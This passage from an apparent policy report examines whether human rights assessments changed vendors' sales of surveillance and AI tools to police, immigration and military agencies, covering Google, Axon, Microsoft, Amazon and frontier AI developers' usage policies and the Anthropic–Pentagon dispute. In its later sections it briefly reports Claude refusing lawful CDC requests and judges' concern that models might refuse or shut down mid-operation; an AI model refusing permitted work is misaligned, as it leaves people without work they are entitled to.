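The assessment passes most of the test because the advice came before the launch, Google's plans closely matched it, and no scandal forced the company to act. Google Cloud credited BSR with "an essential role" in shaping the tool and its policies, and Google's *Respecting rights* gives a similar account, though both come from the company. But Google had already become cautious. Staff protests in 2018 over Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone video, had led it to adopt AI principles, and that December it said it would hold back general-purpose face recognition for the time being. The decision to build something narrow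 therefore came before BSR's work. BSR can fairly be credited with details such as the opt-out and the customer checks, but Google gave up little by adopting them because it was not trying to sell this tool to the police.

### The advice Google received on Project Nimbus

About 15 months later, Google consulted BSR on a much larger decision. Israel's government was seeking suppliers for Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract that Google and Amazon won in 2021. The project's customers include the defence ministry and the Israeli Security Agency, the domestic intelligence service. Israel's military arrests and detains people in the West Bank, so the contract raises many of the same questions as a sale to a police force.

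*Google worried Israeli contract could enable human rights violations*, a *New York Times* report republished by Deccan Herald, draws on internal Google documents obtained by journalists. According to the report, company lawyers, policy staff and outside consultants warned four months before the deal was announced that customers might use Google's cloud to violate people's rights, including in the West Bank.

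BSR recommended that Google withhold AI and machine learning tools from the Israeli military and other sensitive customers, as Google had done in other countries. It also advised Google to check that customers used the services as intended, and to write its AI principles into the contract. Google did not withhold the tools. Israel did not accept the principles, but it agreed that Google could suspend customers who broke the company's terms of service or acceptable use policy.

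That right may be worth little. The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025) quotes an internal report from before the bid, according to which Google would have "very limited visibility" into how customers used the software. Google could not restrict which services or information the government moved to its cloud. According to a second report, written after Google had won, the government's requirements would override Google's terms in any conflict, and Israel could extend the contract for up to 23 years. An Israeli finance ministry lawyer told reporters that the tender did not allow the company to end its service. His statement does not directly contradict the *Times* report, because ending the contract is different from suspending one customer.

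The second report also described the risk that Israel would break the acceptable use policy as "relatively low", because a government should not be posting harmful content. Google's staff had apparently read the policy mainly as rules about illegal content and computer viruses, and such rules would do little to prevent wrongful surveillance or detention.

Google probably went ahead with Nimbus for commercial reasons. According to the *Times*, it expected $525 million from the defence ministry between 2021 and 2028 and $208 million from the rest of central government, with total revenue of $1.26 billion over seven years. The Intercept cites a much higher estimate of $3.3 billion for 2023 to 2027, probably because it also covers sales to banks and private companies. Either sum is small for Google, which had sales of $258 billion in 2021, but its cloud business was behind Amazon's and Microsoft's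 and needed government customers. Google says that Nimbus is for ordinary commercial cloud work and is not aimed at sensitive military or intelligence tasks.

The two cases are probably the closest thing to a controlled comparison on the public record. BSR advised Google before both decisions, so neither late timing nor a lack of expertise explains the difference. Google set the terms for the celebrity tool and gave up customers it was not pursuing. The buyer set the terms for Nimbus, and following BSR's advice would have limited what Google could sell to its largest expected customer.

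BSR's advice still had a consequence, because under the UN Guiding Principles, what a company knew counts towards whether it contributed to harm. International lawyers told The Intercept that Google's awareness of the risks could also expose it to legal liability. A general counsel may therefore conclude that it is safer not to commission an assessment.

### Axon's ethics board and face recognition

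The American company Axon makes the Taser stun gun and is the main supplier of police body cameras in the United States. In 2018 it set up a board of outside experts to advise it on AI. The *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (Axon AI Ethics Board, 2019) explains how the board worked. Its eleven members came from fields including policing, computer science and civil liberties. Axon gave each of them $5,000 a year and offered another $5,000 for each of the two full meetings held annually. The board had no veto, but it could question engineers about unreleased products. Members had to keep what they learned confidential until Axon made the product public.

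In that June 2019 report, the board concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough to be ethically justified on body cameras, and it asked Axon to commit not to develop face-matching products. Axon announced that month that it would not put the technology on its cameras, and its founder, Rick Smith, cited "serious ethical concerns", according to *Police cam maker nixes facial recognition deployment* (2019).

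The board deserves much of the credit, because it gave its advice first and Axon cited it. Axon also faced other pressures. San Francisco had banned its own agencies from using face recognition in May, and the technology was becoming unpopular. Axon had no face-matching camera on sale, so it gave up only a possible future product.

The decision lasted about six years, until police in the Canadian city of Edmonton began testing face recognition on Axon cameras in December 2025. The test involved about 50 officers and a watchlist of roughly 7,000 people. *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*, an Associated Press story in the Daily Herald, reports that officers were not told of matches during the test and that staff reviewed them later at the station. Smith called the test "early-stage field research" and said the technology had become much more accurate.

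Better accuracy addresses only part of the board's objection. In 2019 the board had also asked for evidence of benefits and for an open, democratic process before any city adopted face recognition. Barry Friedman, a law professor and former chair of the board, said the Edmonton test lacked transparency and accountability. Alberta's privacy commissioner received the police's privacy assessment on the day they announced the trial. The police replied that they had to submit the assessment but did not need the commissioner's approval, and the city's police commission had reviewed the plan in September without objecting, according to Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial*. As of April 2026, the police had not reported on the results.

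The board therefore delayed face recognition on Axon's cameras but did not stop it. The six-year delay was still useful if the software made fewer mistakes by the time officers tried it. Axon could show whether it did by publishing its laboratory evaluations, as Friedman has asked it to.

### The Taser drones

The same board had far less influence in 2022, when Axon wanted to mount Tasers on drones. The company first proposed a small pilot in which police would use a drone only where it might save them from firing a gun. The board voted 8–4 against the pilot and set out the controls it would want if Axon went ahead anyway.

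On 2 June, about a week after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a far more ambitious plan to place armed drones, linked to cameras and AI surveillance, in schools and other public places. Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) says the company bypassed its commitment to consult the board. Friedman told The Markup (2023) that he had "begged" Smith not to announce the plan without consulting the board.

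Axon halted the project within days. Al-Sibai reported in *Most of Company’s Ethics Board Resigns in Disgust Over Taser-Wielding Drones* that nine of the 12 members resigned anyway. The board's vote cannot explain the halt, because Axon had just announced a much bigger project than the one the board had rejected. Public criticism and the threat of mass resignations are more likely causes. The members' influence in this case came from their ability to resign publicly, which they could use only once. Axon later bought a maker of military drones.

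In their statement, the departing members also credited the board with persuading Axon to withdraw a tool for collecting social media data and to support legislation on number-plate readers. They had some reason to overstate their record, but they made these claims while accusing the company of ignoring them, which makes the claims a little more believable.

### Microsoft's and Amazon's limits on face recognition

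The best-known refusals to sell to the police came in a single week in June 2020, during nationwide protests over the death of George Floyd, a Black man who died on 25 May after a Minneapolis police officer knelt on his neck. IBM said on 8 June that it would leave the face recognition market. Amazon paused police use of its Rekognition service on 10 June, and Microsoft promised the next day not to sell face recognition to US police departments until there was a national law.

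Neither Amazon nor Microsoft pointed to an assessment that recommended this. Campaigners had pressed them for years. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union used Rekognition to compare members of Congress with police mugshots, and it wrongly matched 28 of them (Fortune, 2020). The timing suggests that the protests and the competitors' announcements were the main causes. Microsoft gave up no existing police customers, because it was not supplying facial recognition software to any US police department at the time (Los Angeles Times, *Microsoft says it won’t sell facial recognition software to police*, 2020).

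Less visible reviews probably did affect the two companies' decisions. In early 2020, before the pause, Amazon's cloud arm, AWS, consulted police customers and civil society groups about its contract terms. AWS said this led to new conditions, including a requirement that police publicly disclose their use of Rekognition in criminal investigations. Biometric Update reported that Microsoft also says it vetoed a California police department's request for live face recognition on body and dashboard cameras. If Microsoft's account is complete, an internal review stopped a sale. Microsoft has not published the review, so outsiders cannot check its findings.

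Both limits have outlasted the protests. Amazon extended its pause in May 2021 without giving a reason, according to WHDH. AWS's May 2026 terms still impose a moratorium on police departments comparing faces in criminal investigations, except to find missing people. Read literally, the terms might allow ICE to use Rekognition to find someone to deport, because immigration arrests in the United States are often civil matters and ICE is not normally called a police department.

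After the Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was using Rekognition, Computer Weekly asked Amazon whether the moratorium covered federal agencies. A spokesperson denied that the company had relaxed the moratorium and said that nothing in the disclosure showed a violation, since Rekognition has many functions besides comparing faces. Separately, a former employee claims in a UK lawsuit that Amazon sold Rekognition to British police. Amazon denies allowing police to use the face comparison feature, according to Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition*.

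Microsoft's ban also has limits. Its April 2025 code of conduct forbids face recognition by or for a "state or local police department" in the United States, but does not name federal agencies. It does prohibit law enforcement agencies worldwide from using live face recognition on mobile cameras to identify people in uncontrolled settings. Customers who want to identify faces for other purposes must apply to Microsoft, which vets each proposed use. A federal immigration service could therefore still apply, though officers scanning people in the street with their phones would probably break the rule on mobile cameras.

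### The cases side by side

The table below covers these cases and the main ones from earlier sections. The last column applies the test for giving an assessment credit.

| Case | Outcome | Likely cause | Credit for an assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google celebrity tool, 2019 | Redesign and conditions | BSR's advice, within limits Google had already set | Yes, for the details |
| Google and Project Nimbus, 2021 | Signed without the main limits BSR proposed | Buyer's terms and the value of government business | Little or none |
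| Axon face recognition, 2019 | Refusal, then a trial in 2025 | Ethics board, helped by public opposition | Mostly |
| Axon Taser drones, 2022 | Announced, then halted | Public criticism and resignations | No |
| Amazon's terms for police, early 2020 | New conditions | Internal review with outside consultation | Probably |
| Amazon's police moratorium, June 2020 | Refusal, still in force in May 2026 | Protests and competitors' decisions | No |
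| Microsoft's police ban, June 2020 | Refusal, still in its 2025 code | Protests and competitors' decisions | No |
| Microsoft and the California police | Refusal | Internal review, by its own account | Probably |
| Microsoft's US police and immigration sales, 2023 | No known change to any sale | Assessment came after the contracts | No |
| Microsoft's Israeli military customer, 2025 | Partial suspension | Press reports, which a second review partly confirmed | Shared |
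| Thomson Reuters and ICE | Contracts renewed and expanded | No published finding about ICE | No |
| Nokia's government surveillance network | Conditional approval | Sales screening | Yes, by its own account |
| Nokia's withdrawal from a country | Exit | Its own monitoring, as conditions worsened | Partly |
| Palantir and ICE's deportation branch | Declined by 2020, accepted in 2025 | Stated concern about abuses; reversal unexplained | Unclear |
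| Cellebrite in Serbia, 2025 | Suspension of some customers | Amnesty's evidence from victims' phones | No |
| South Wales Police, 2020 | Pause, bias tests, then resumption | Court ruling | No |
| UK age estimation | Contract signed after longer testing | Ministers' wish to use the tool | Only for the delay |

Most of the changes credited to assessments were conditions and redesigns. None of the entries shows a vendor giving up a large existing contract with an enforcement agency because assessors advised it. Nokia's withdrawal comes closest, but the company named neither the country nor the customers, so the cost to Nokia is unknown.

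The argument that another supplier will step in applies to these refusals too. Allison-Hope, Kelley and colleagues (2025), a Google team and a former BSR adviser, extend it to AI companies in general in *Ten Insights From Other Domains That Inform Responsible AI Frameworks*, based on their professional experience rather than outcome data. The face recognition market gives the argument some support, since Amazon and Microsoft stayed out and ICE now scans faces using technology from NEC.

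### Why the known cases are misleading

The table is not a random sample, so the share of successes in it is a poor guide to how often assessments succeed. Some of the best results never become public, because a vendor that turns down a police force has no obvious reason to announce it and may have promised the customer confidentiality. BSR's *Human Rights Assessments in the Decisive Decade* acknowledges that most of the assessments BSR had carried out for technology companies over ten years were unpublished. Refusals could be far more common than they appear.

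Failures are also easier to find once they cause a scandal, because journalists investigate a contract after someone leaks a document or an officer arrests the wrong person, and rarely write about an uneventful sale. The Google cases illustrate both problems. Google chose to publish BSR's summary on the celebrity tool, but BSR's advice on Nimbus became known only because someone leaked internal documents.

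Companies also choose what to assess and how much of it. They can assess a product whose risks are easy to fix and exclude their lucrative contracts, as Microsoft did in 2023 when it left out its contracts with agencies. Good results for such a product are then weak evidence about the excluded contracts. This bias makes assessments look more effective than they are. Secrecy about refusals has the opposite effect, and nobody has the data to say which effect is larger.

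The answer also depends on when the judgement is made. In 2020, Axon's decision on face recognition looked like a lasting refusal, and Palantir was still declining deportation work.

### Experiments in other industries

Researchers can avoid some of these biases by choosing the cases themselves. Nobody appears to have run a controlled study of human rights assessments at companies that sell to enforcement agencies, but researchers have run experiments on related questions in factories.

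*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested whether it matters who pays the assessor, using 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. The plants normally hired their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just under the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants went on to pollute less.

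This is good evidence that a paying client can distort an audit. The client's influence could be stronger in a human rights assessment, because the findings depend so heavily on judgement. A second measurement can expose a false pollution reading, but no instrument can show whether Microsoft "contributed" to an abuse or was "directly linked" to it. On the other hand, a human rights consultancy may care more about its reputation than an anonymous pollution auditor does.

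Research on supply chains gives modest grounds for optimism. *Does Monitoring Improve Labor Standards?* (Locke, Qin and Brause, 2007) analysed audits of more than 800 Nike suppliers and found that monitoring alone achieved little. *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (Boudreau, 2024) reports an experiment in which 29 clothing companies enforced a legal requirement for worker safety committees at half of 84 supplier factories in Bangladesh, chosen at random. Compliance rose and safety improved slightly, with no loss of wages or jobs, but badly managed factories did not improve.

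An AI vendor could probably achieve less than these findings suggest. A clothing company buys from the factory it wants to change and can take its orders elsewhere. Palantir is ICE's supplier, so ICE pays Palantir and has much of the bargaining power. The result for badly managed factories also suggests that an agency with weak supervision may be the least able to follow a vendor's conditions.

### Assessments by governments

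Studies of government assessments are closer to the subject because they cover some of the agencies that these vendors supply. US law has required federal agencies to assess the privacy effects of new information systems since 2002. In *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies*, Bamberger and Mulligan (2008) compared two programmes that used radio chips, the State Department's electronic passport and a border entry system at the Department of Homeland Security. Homeland Security considered privacy much earlier and more thoroughly, while the State Department added important protections to the passport only after strong public criticism. Bamberger and Mulligan attributed much of the difference to Homeland Security's privacy office, whose experts had status within the department and some independence from it.

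Both agencies were under the same law, so the legal duty to write an assessment cannot explain the difference. Two cases are too few to prove that the privacy office made the difference. Its influence may not have lasted, since ICE began using Mobile Fortify before finishing its impact assessment.

There is less evidence on assessments of algorithms. Canada requires its federal departments to complete one before they use automated systems to make or support many administrative decisions. Departments fill in a questionnaire that determines the system's impact level, from one to four, and higher levels bring stricter requirements, such as outside review. The EU AI Act's assessment does not tie its result to specific safeguards in this way. But Canada's requirement does not show how many departments dropped or changed a system because of an assessment. In 2021 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British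 research organisation, and its partners reviewed more than 40 government policies on accountability for algorithms and found little evidence about the policies' effects.

Another approach is to start with abandoned systems and ask why they ended. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) covers 61 automated systems that public bodies in several countries had paused or cancelled. Recurring reasons included doubts about whether the systems worked, legal challenges, and criticism from the press and civil society. This approach identifies the causes of change more directly than counting assessments does. But it cannot give a success rate, because it leaves out systems that stayed in use and those that an early assessment stopped before outsiders heard of them.

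New York City offers the closest test for surveillance technology. Under its POST Act of 2020, the police must publish an "impact and use policy" for each surveillance tool and take public comments. In 2021 they published 36 policies, including one for the Domain Awareness System, which Microsoft had helped to build. The city's inspector general for the police reviewed the policies in 2022 and found that they relied heavily on general language and sometimes grouped different technologies together.

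Neither the city council nor the public can refuse a tool under the act, and most of the 36 policies described technology the police already had. The act therefore mainly tests disclosure after purchase and provides little evidence about assessments made beforehand. The policies still gave researchers and lawyers a list of what the police use. A vendor's disclosure could be similarly useful even if it didn't affect any sales.

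Benchmarks compare many companies, but they measure what companies publish. The 2020 Corporate Human Rights Benchmark rated 229 large companies, and nearly half scored zero on every due diligence indicator. The technology companies it rated made hardware, so cloud and software vendors were missing. Ranking Digital Rights, a research project on privacy and free expression, covered Amazon, Google and Microsoft in its 2022 scorecard of 14 online platforms, where the top score was 56 percent. The scorecard focuses on how companies treat their users, but a person whom ICE locates through an app is not a user of that app. A good score on either benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a company screens its police customers well.

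### What tends to go with change

Assessments seem to change the terms of a sale only when the advice comes early. BSR worked on the celebrity tool before its launch, and Axon's board considered face recognition before the company had a product. The studies of Microsoft's US sales and of Thomson Reuters came after the contracts, when any change would have meant reopening a deal. Even early advice did not stop Nimbus or the announcement of the Taser drones. A late assessment can still affect how an agency uses a tool. Essex Police in England paused live face recognition for further evaluation after an assessment warned of possible bias.

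In both of those cases, the advisers had no authority to stop the project. Google's cloud chief, Thomas Kurian, was to approve the Nimbus bid personally, with the risks set out for him. That makes one person accountable, but he is also the executive responsible for the revenue. Nokia's council and Microsoft's internal reviewers can refuse a sale, which may be why their reviews have led to refusals. An outside adviser with no veto can still make it harder for a company to proceed, for example if the company must explain in writing why it rejected the advice.

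Advisers have more influence when their advice is published. Axon's board published its objections to face recognition, so when the company returned to the idea in 2025, reporters could compare the new trial with the earlier conditions. Google could set aside BSR's advice on Nimbus without explaining itself to anyone outside the company, and did so for more than three years before the documents leaked. But engineers may be less candid with assessors if everything is published. Axon let board members speak once a product was public, which is a reasonable compromise for new products but works less well for confidential contracts, which may never become public.

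Outside access matters most after deployment. Amnesty's researchers examined phones in Serbia, reporters found sources inside Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, and the National Physical Laboratory tested NEC's software for the British police. All three groups had evidence that did not depend on the vendor's account. An assessor who sees only what the vendor supplies can find contradictions in it, but they are unlikely to learn how officers behave.

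The money at stake complicates all of these explanations. The clearest successes cost the vendors little, since Google did not want the customers it gave up and Axon had no product to withdraw. Early assessments may look effective partly because a company has less to lose before it signs a contract. Separating the effect of timing from that of cost would take more cases like Nimbus, in which the advice came early and following it would have been expensive. Vendors and their consultants hold the records of those cases, and could release them years later, without customers' names, at little commercial risk.

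## How frontier AI developers handle government customers now

Frontier AI developers train the most capable general-purpose models, and the US government buys from all the leading American developers. Their work for police and immigration agencies is harder to trace than their military work, because officers often use the models through another company's product.

### How the models reach police and immigration agencies

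Frontier AI developers reach immigration and border agencies most directly through sales to the whole government. In August and September 2025, the General Services Administration (GSA), the US procurement agency, agreed deals that let federal agencies, including the Department of Homeland Security, use models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI for a dollar or less. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Homeland Security's leaders ordered firewall blocks against Anthropic's tools after President Trump told agencies to drop the company in February 2026. The court's order does not show whether immigration officers had been using those tools, or for what.

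In March 2024 the *New York Times* reported that the US Department of Homeland Security would run pilots with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, including work on trafficking investigations and training immigration officials.

Agencies get other models through vendors. Axon's Draft One, which turns body camera audio into a first draft of a police report, ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo when it launched in 2024. Homeland Security does not name the language models inside Palantir's Elite app in its inventory, so outsiders cannot tell which developer's rules apply when ICE uses the app to map addresses.

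Some officers use general-purpose AI assistants that nobody bought for police work. West Midlands Police in England supported a ban on Israeli fans with intelligence that cited a football match that never took place. In January 2026 the force's chief constable admitted that the fictitious match came from Microsoft's Copilot, which relies largely on OpenAI's models. In Chicago, Judge Sara Ellis noted in November 2025 that body camera footage showed an immigration agent asking ChatGPT to write a use-of-force report from a short description and some images. A developer that screens only its large government contracts would miss both uses.

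No public contract appears to show any of the four developers selling a model directly to ICE or a police force for finding or identifying people. An unpublished one could exist, but most known links are through vendors, cloud providers and general office tools.

### What the usage policies allow

A usage policy is a developer's published set of rules on what customers may do with its models. The table compares policy versions from 2024 and 2025. Developers revise these rules often, and a government contract can replace them.

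| Developer and version | Surveillance | Biometric identification | Predictive policing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2025 | No tracking of a person's location or communications without consent | No face recognition for such tracking | Prohibited by name |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | No monitoring or profiling of people through private information without authorisation | No face databases without consent; no live remote identification in public for law enforcement | No predictions based solely on personal traits or profiling |
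| Google, December 2024 | No tracking or monitoring without consent | No use of biometrics without legally required consent | No specific rule |
| xAI, January 2025 | General ban on violating privacy | No specific rule | No specific rule |

Anthropic's policy is the strictest of the four on policing, but its rule against tracking people without their consent is hard to apply literally. Suspects rarely consent, so the rule would exclude much ordinary detective work. Anthropic also allows back-office and analytical work for law enforcement, so its staff must decide which analysis counts as tracking.

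OpenAI's rules closely follow the EU AI Act's list of banned practices and have the same gaps. The word "solely" in the rule on crime prediction may allow predictions that also draw on an arrest record. The rule on live remote identification might not cover an officer who photographs a woman standing in front of him, as an officer did in Woodburn.

Elite is a harder case for all four policies. OpenAI, Google and xAI would probably allow Elite's language model to copy an address from a warrant, because the agency holds the warrant lawfully and the model does not identify faces. Anthropic's rule on tracking comes closest to forbidding it, but Palantir could argue that reading a recorded address is not tracking. The policies mostly classify tasks, and copying an address is harmless until officers act on it.

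Some developers also make exceptions for governments. Since 2024, Anthropic has been willing to adapt its terms for selected agencies, for example to allow lawful analysis of foreign intelligence. OpenAI requires customers to get its approval for national security and intelligence uses. Google reserves the right to make exceptions where it judges that the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. xAI's short policy includes no separate arrangement for governments.

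Semafor reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had turned down requests from contractors working with federal law enforcement because it would not exempt domestic surveillance from its usage rules. The rules affected agencies including the FBI, the Secret Service and ICE. Trump administration officials complained that the rules were vague and that Anthropic might be enforcing them selectively for political reasons. Anthropic does not appear to have published how it reviewed the requests, which could have answered the complaint.

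### Human rights commitments

Of Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, only Google has the usual human rights commitments. It has pledged to follow the UN Guiding Principles, was a founding member of the Global Network Initiative (GNI), and published a summary of BSR's assessment of its celebrity recognition tool. The other three do not appear to have endorsed the Guiding Principles as companies, joined the GNI or published a human rights impact assessment of a government sale.

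Anthropic drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights for the first "constitution" it used to train its model, Claude. This can affect how Claude answers an officer's question, but it does not determine which agencies Anthropic supplies.

Despite its public commitments, Google did not follow BSR's main advice on Project Nimbus. In February 2025 it dropped its pledge not to build surveillance technology that violates international norms, although its new AI principles still mention human rights. A public commitment gives outsiders a standard to hold a company to, but it is weak evidence of how the company screens its customers.

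### What frontier safety frameworks leave out

All four companies publish a frontier safety framework, a plan for testing whether a new model has dangerous capabilities and for adding safeguards if it does. The frameworks focus on catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, major cyberattacks and models that escape human control. OpenAI's 2025 framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to publish such a framework. Its threshold for catastrophic risk is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

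Ten thousand wrongful detentions would not meet either definition unless they also caused deaths or injuries on that scale. The harm would affect households one at a time and might never look like an incident.

Under these frameworks, developers also test the model but largely don't assess the customer. A model that passes every test for weapons knowledge can be used to read warrants for ICE or contracts for a law firm. Developers have a fair reason to keep the frameworks narrow, because some capabilities are dangerous for almost anyone to have and need special precautions. But a company can comply fully with its framework without asking whom an immigration agency will arrest.

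European rules go slightly further. Under the EU AI Act, the "systemic risk" of a powerful model can include harm to fundamental rights. Under the accompanying code of practice, developers should consider such harm when they look for risks. But police surveillance is not one of the four risks that every signatory must assess, which are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

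### Anthropic's limits and the Pentagon's demand

Anthropic's dispute with the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) shows most clearly how a frontier developer negotiates with a government. The dispute was about military use, but it tested whether any vendor can hold a government to limits on surveillance.

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each (CDAO, 2025). The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 heavily redacted pages of the paperwork, obtained through a lawsuit. All four companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes that included intelligence, logistics and "warfighting", take part in exercises with the military, and forecast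 the risks of their own products. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, called this self-reporting a conflict of interest. Her criticism is reasonable, but the contracts also gave the developers briefings on military missions, and an outside assessor would need that sort of information and seldom gets it.

By January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy for military customers was looser than its commercial policy. It permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The two remaining limits barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic could not enforce either technically. The special version of Claude for these customers recorded risk scores for users' prompts, but Anthropic could not see the scores or the prompts.

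In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to include the "any lawful use" wording in all its AI contracts.

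Emil Michael, the official leading the negotiations, later said Anthropic had suggested that the military could call the company in real time to request an exception. Commanders could reasonably object to making such a call in the middle of an operation. However, the court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy, and Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

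Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats a company as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential. Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

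The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. He formalised the label on 3 March. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

This case differs from those of earlier vendors, whose best-documented refusals cost them little. Anthropic knew about the threat before it refused, and it later told the court that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. But the case does not directly support human rights assessments, because the company based its position on its own model testing and stated values.

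### The court rulings and where the case stands

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled largely for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it publicly, had given Anthropic no chance to respond beforehand, and had misused a law about sabotage by an "adversary". She also found that orders by Homeland Security and other agencies to stop using Claude were unlawful. Under her ruling, every agency can still choose another supplier for ordinary reasons.

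The Washington appeals court reached the opposite result on the second law. In April it declined to suspend the label while it heard the case, and on 25 September it upheld the label two to one, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority considered the label a reasonable response to Anthropic's refusal and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down during military operations.

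The two courts ruled differently partly because the laws they applied are worded differently. The law in the Washington case covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or manipulate a system, which is broader than the other law's "adversary". But the courts also disagreed about the government's motive, a disagreement that the legal definitions can't resolve.

The evidence before Judge Lin made sabotage by Anthropic implausible, because the company could not alter a deployed model or switch it off, and the Pentagon tested each new version before using it. Katsas's concern is more plausible if it means that Claude might refuse an instruction because of its training. At the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, he stressed that the model was unpredictable, and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "black box". Claude had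 refused some requests from the US public health agency, the CDC, in 2025, but the CDC was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. A buyer worried about refusals can test for them or buy something else without imposing a label that also keeps Anthropic out of other companies' military contracts.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the panel for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* that the ruling leaves other contractors unsure what might count as a risk. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit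 Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, judged a rehearing likely because the same court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The label under the second law remains in effect for now.

The Pentagon has meanwhile signed agreements with seven other AI companies, according to PYMNTS's *Pentagon Links With 7 AI Giants After Anthropic Dispute*. In September, officials expected to move all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). This supports the argument that another vendor will step in, but the move took more than six months, even with determined leadership and several willing competitors.

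### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI agreed terms for classified military work on 27 February, the day of Hegseth's deadline. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the deal "definitely rushed". OpenAI says the signed agreement rules out use for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or making high-stakes automated decisions.

On paper, these limits are close to Anthropic's. The main difference is that OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's "all lawful purposes" wording and tied its limits largely to existing law. OpenAI also said it would run the model in the cloud with its own safety systems and keep security-cleared staff involved. If those safeguards work as described, OpenAI could be better placed than Anthropic was to notice a breach. The contract papers confirm that OpenAI engineers can work inside military units, but the government blacked out the whole section on "System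 Oversight", so outsiders cannot check what those engineers are allowed to see or stop.

After a backlash, OpenAI announced changes to the terms within days. The new wording bars intentional domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons", including through personal data that the government buys. Because the wording says "intentional", the ban may not cover information about Americans that the military collects while looking for somebody else.

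The phrase "U.S. persons" matters even more for immigration enforcement because it normally covers citizens and lawful permanent residents, which leaves out most of the people ICE wants to deport. Anthropic's limit on mass surveillance protected "Americans". If either company copied its military terms into a contract with ICE, those terms would give little protection to the people most at risk.

Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found a clause seeking "minimal refusal rates" in a contract document that the government had released. OpenAI said that the document was an early draft, that it had rejected the clause, and that the signed contract does not contain it. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. OpenAI's account may well be right, and publishing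 the signed clause would show whether it is. At the least, the document shows that the Pentagon wanted a model that would rarely decline its requests.

### The draft clause on refusals

The GSA proposed a similar rule for civilian purchases in March 2026. Its draft contract clause would give the government the right to use an AI system for any lawful purpose. It would also bar the system from refusing to produce an output or analysis because of the contractor's discretionary policies. The GSA took comments in the spring and does not appear to have issued a final version.

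The GSA's draft clause could affect enforcement agencies more than the Pentagon dispute has, because Homeland Security and other civilian departments buy through the GSA. Agencies have a sensible reason to want such a clause, because a model that unpredictably refuses lawful work is a poor tool, as the CDC discovered. But the draft would treat careless refusals and deliberate safeguards alike. If a vendor set its model to refuse searches for everyone in a neighbourhood with an "immigration nexus", the agency could call that a discretionary policy and demand its removal.

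The clause would also make it hard for a vendor to approve a sale with conditions, which Nokia did far more often than it refused one. A vendor barred from adding its own conditions must sell without them or decline the sale. Some vendors would decline, but those that would lose the most by declining would probably sell.

### Who should set the limits

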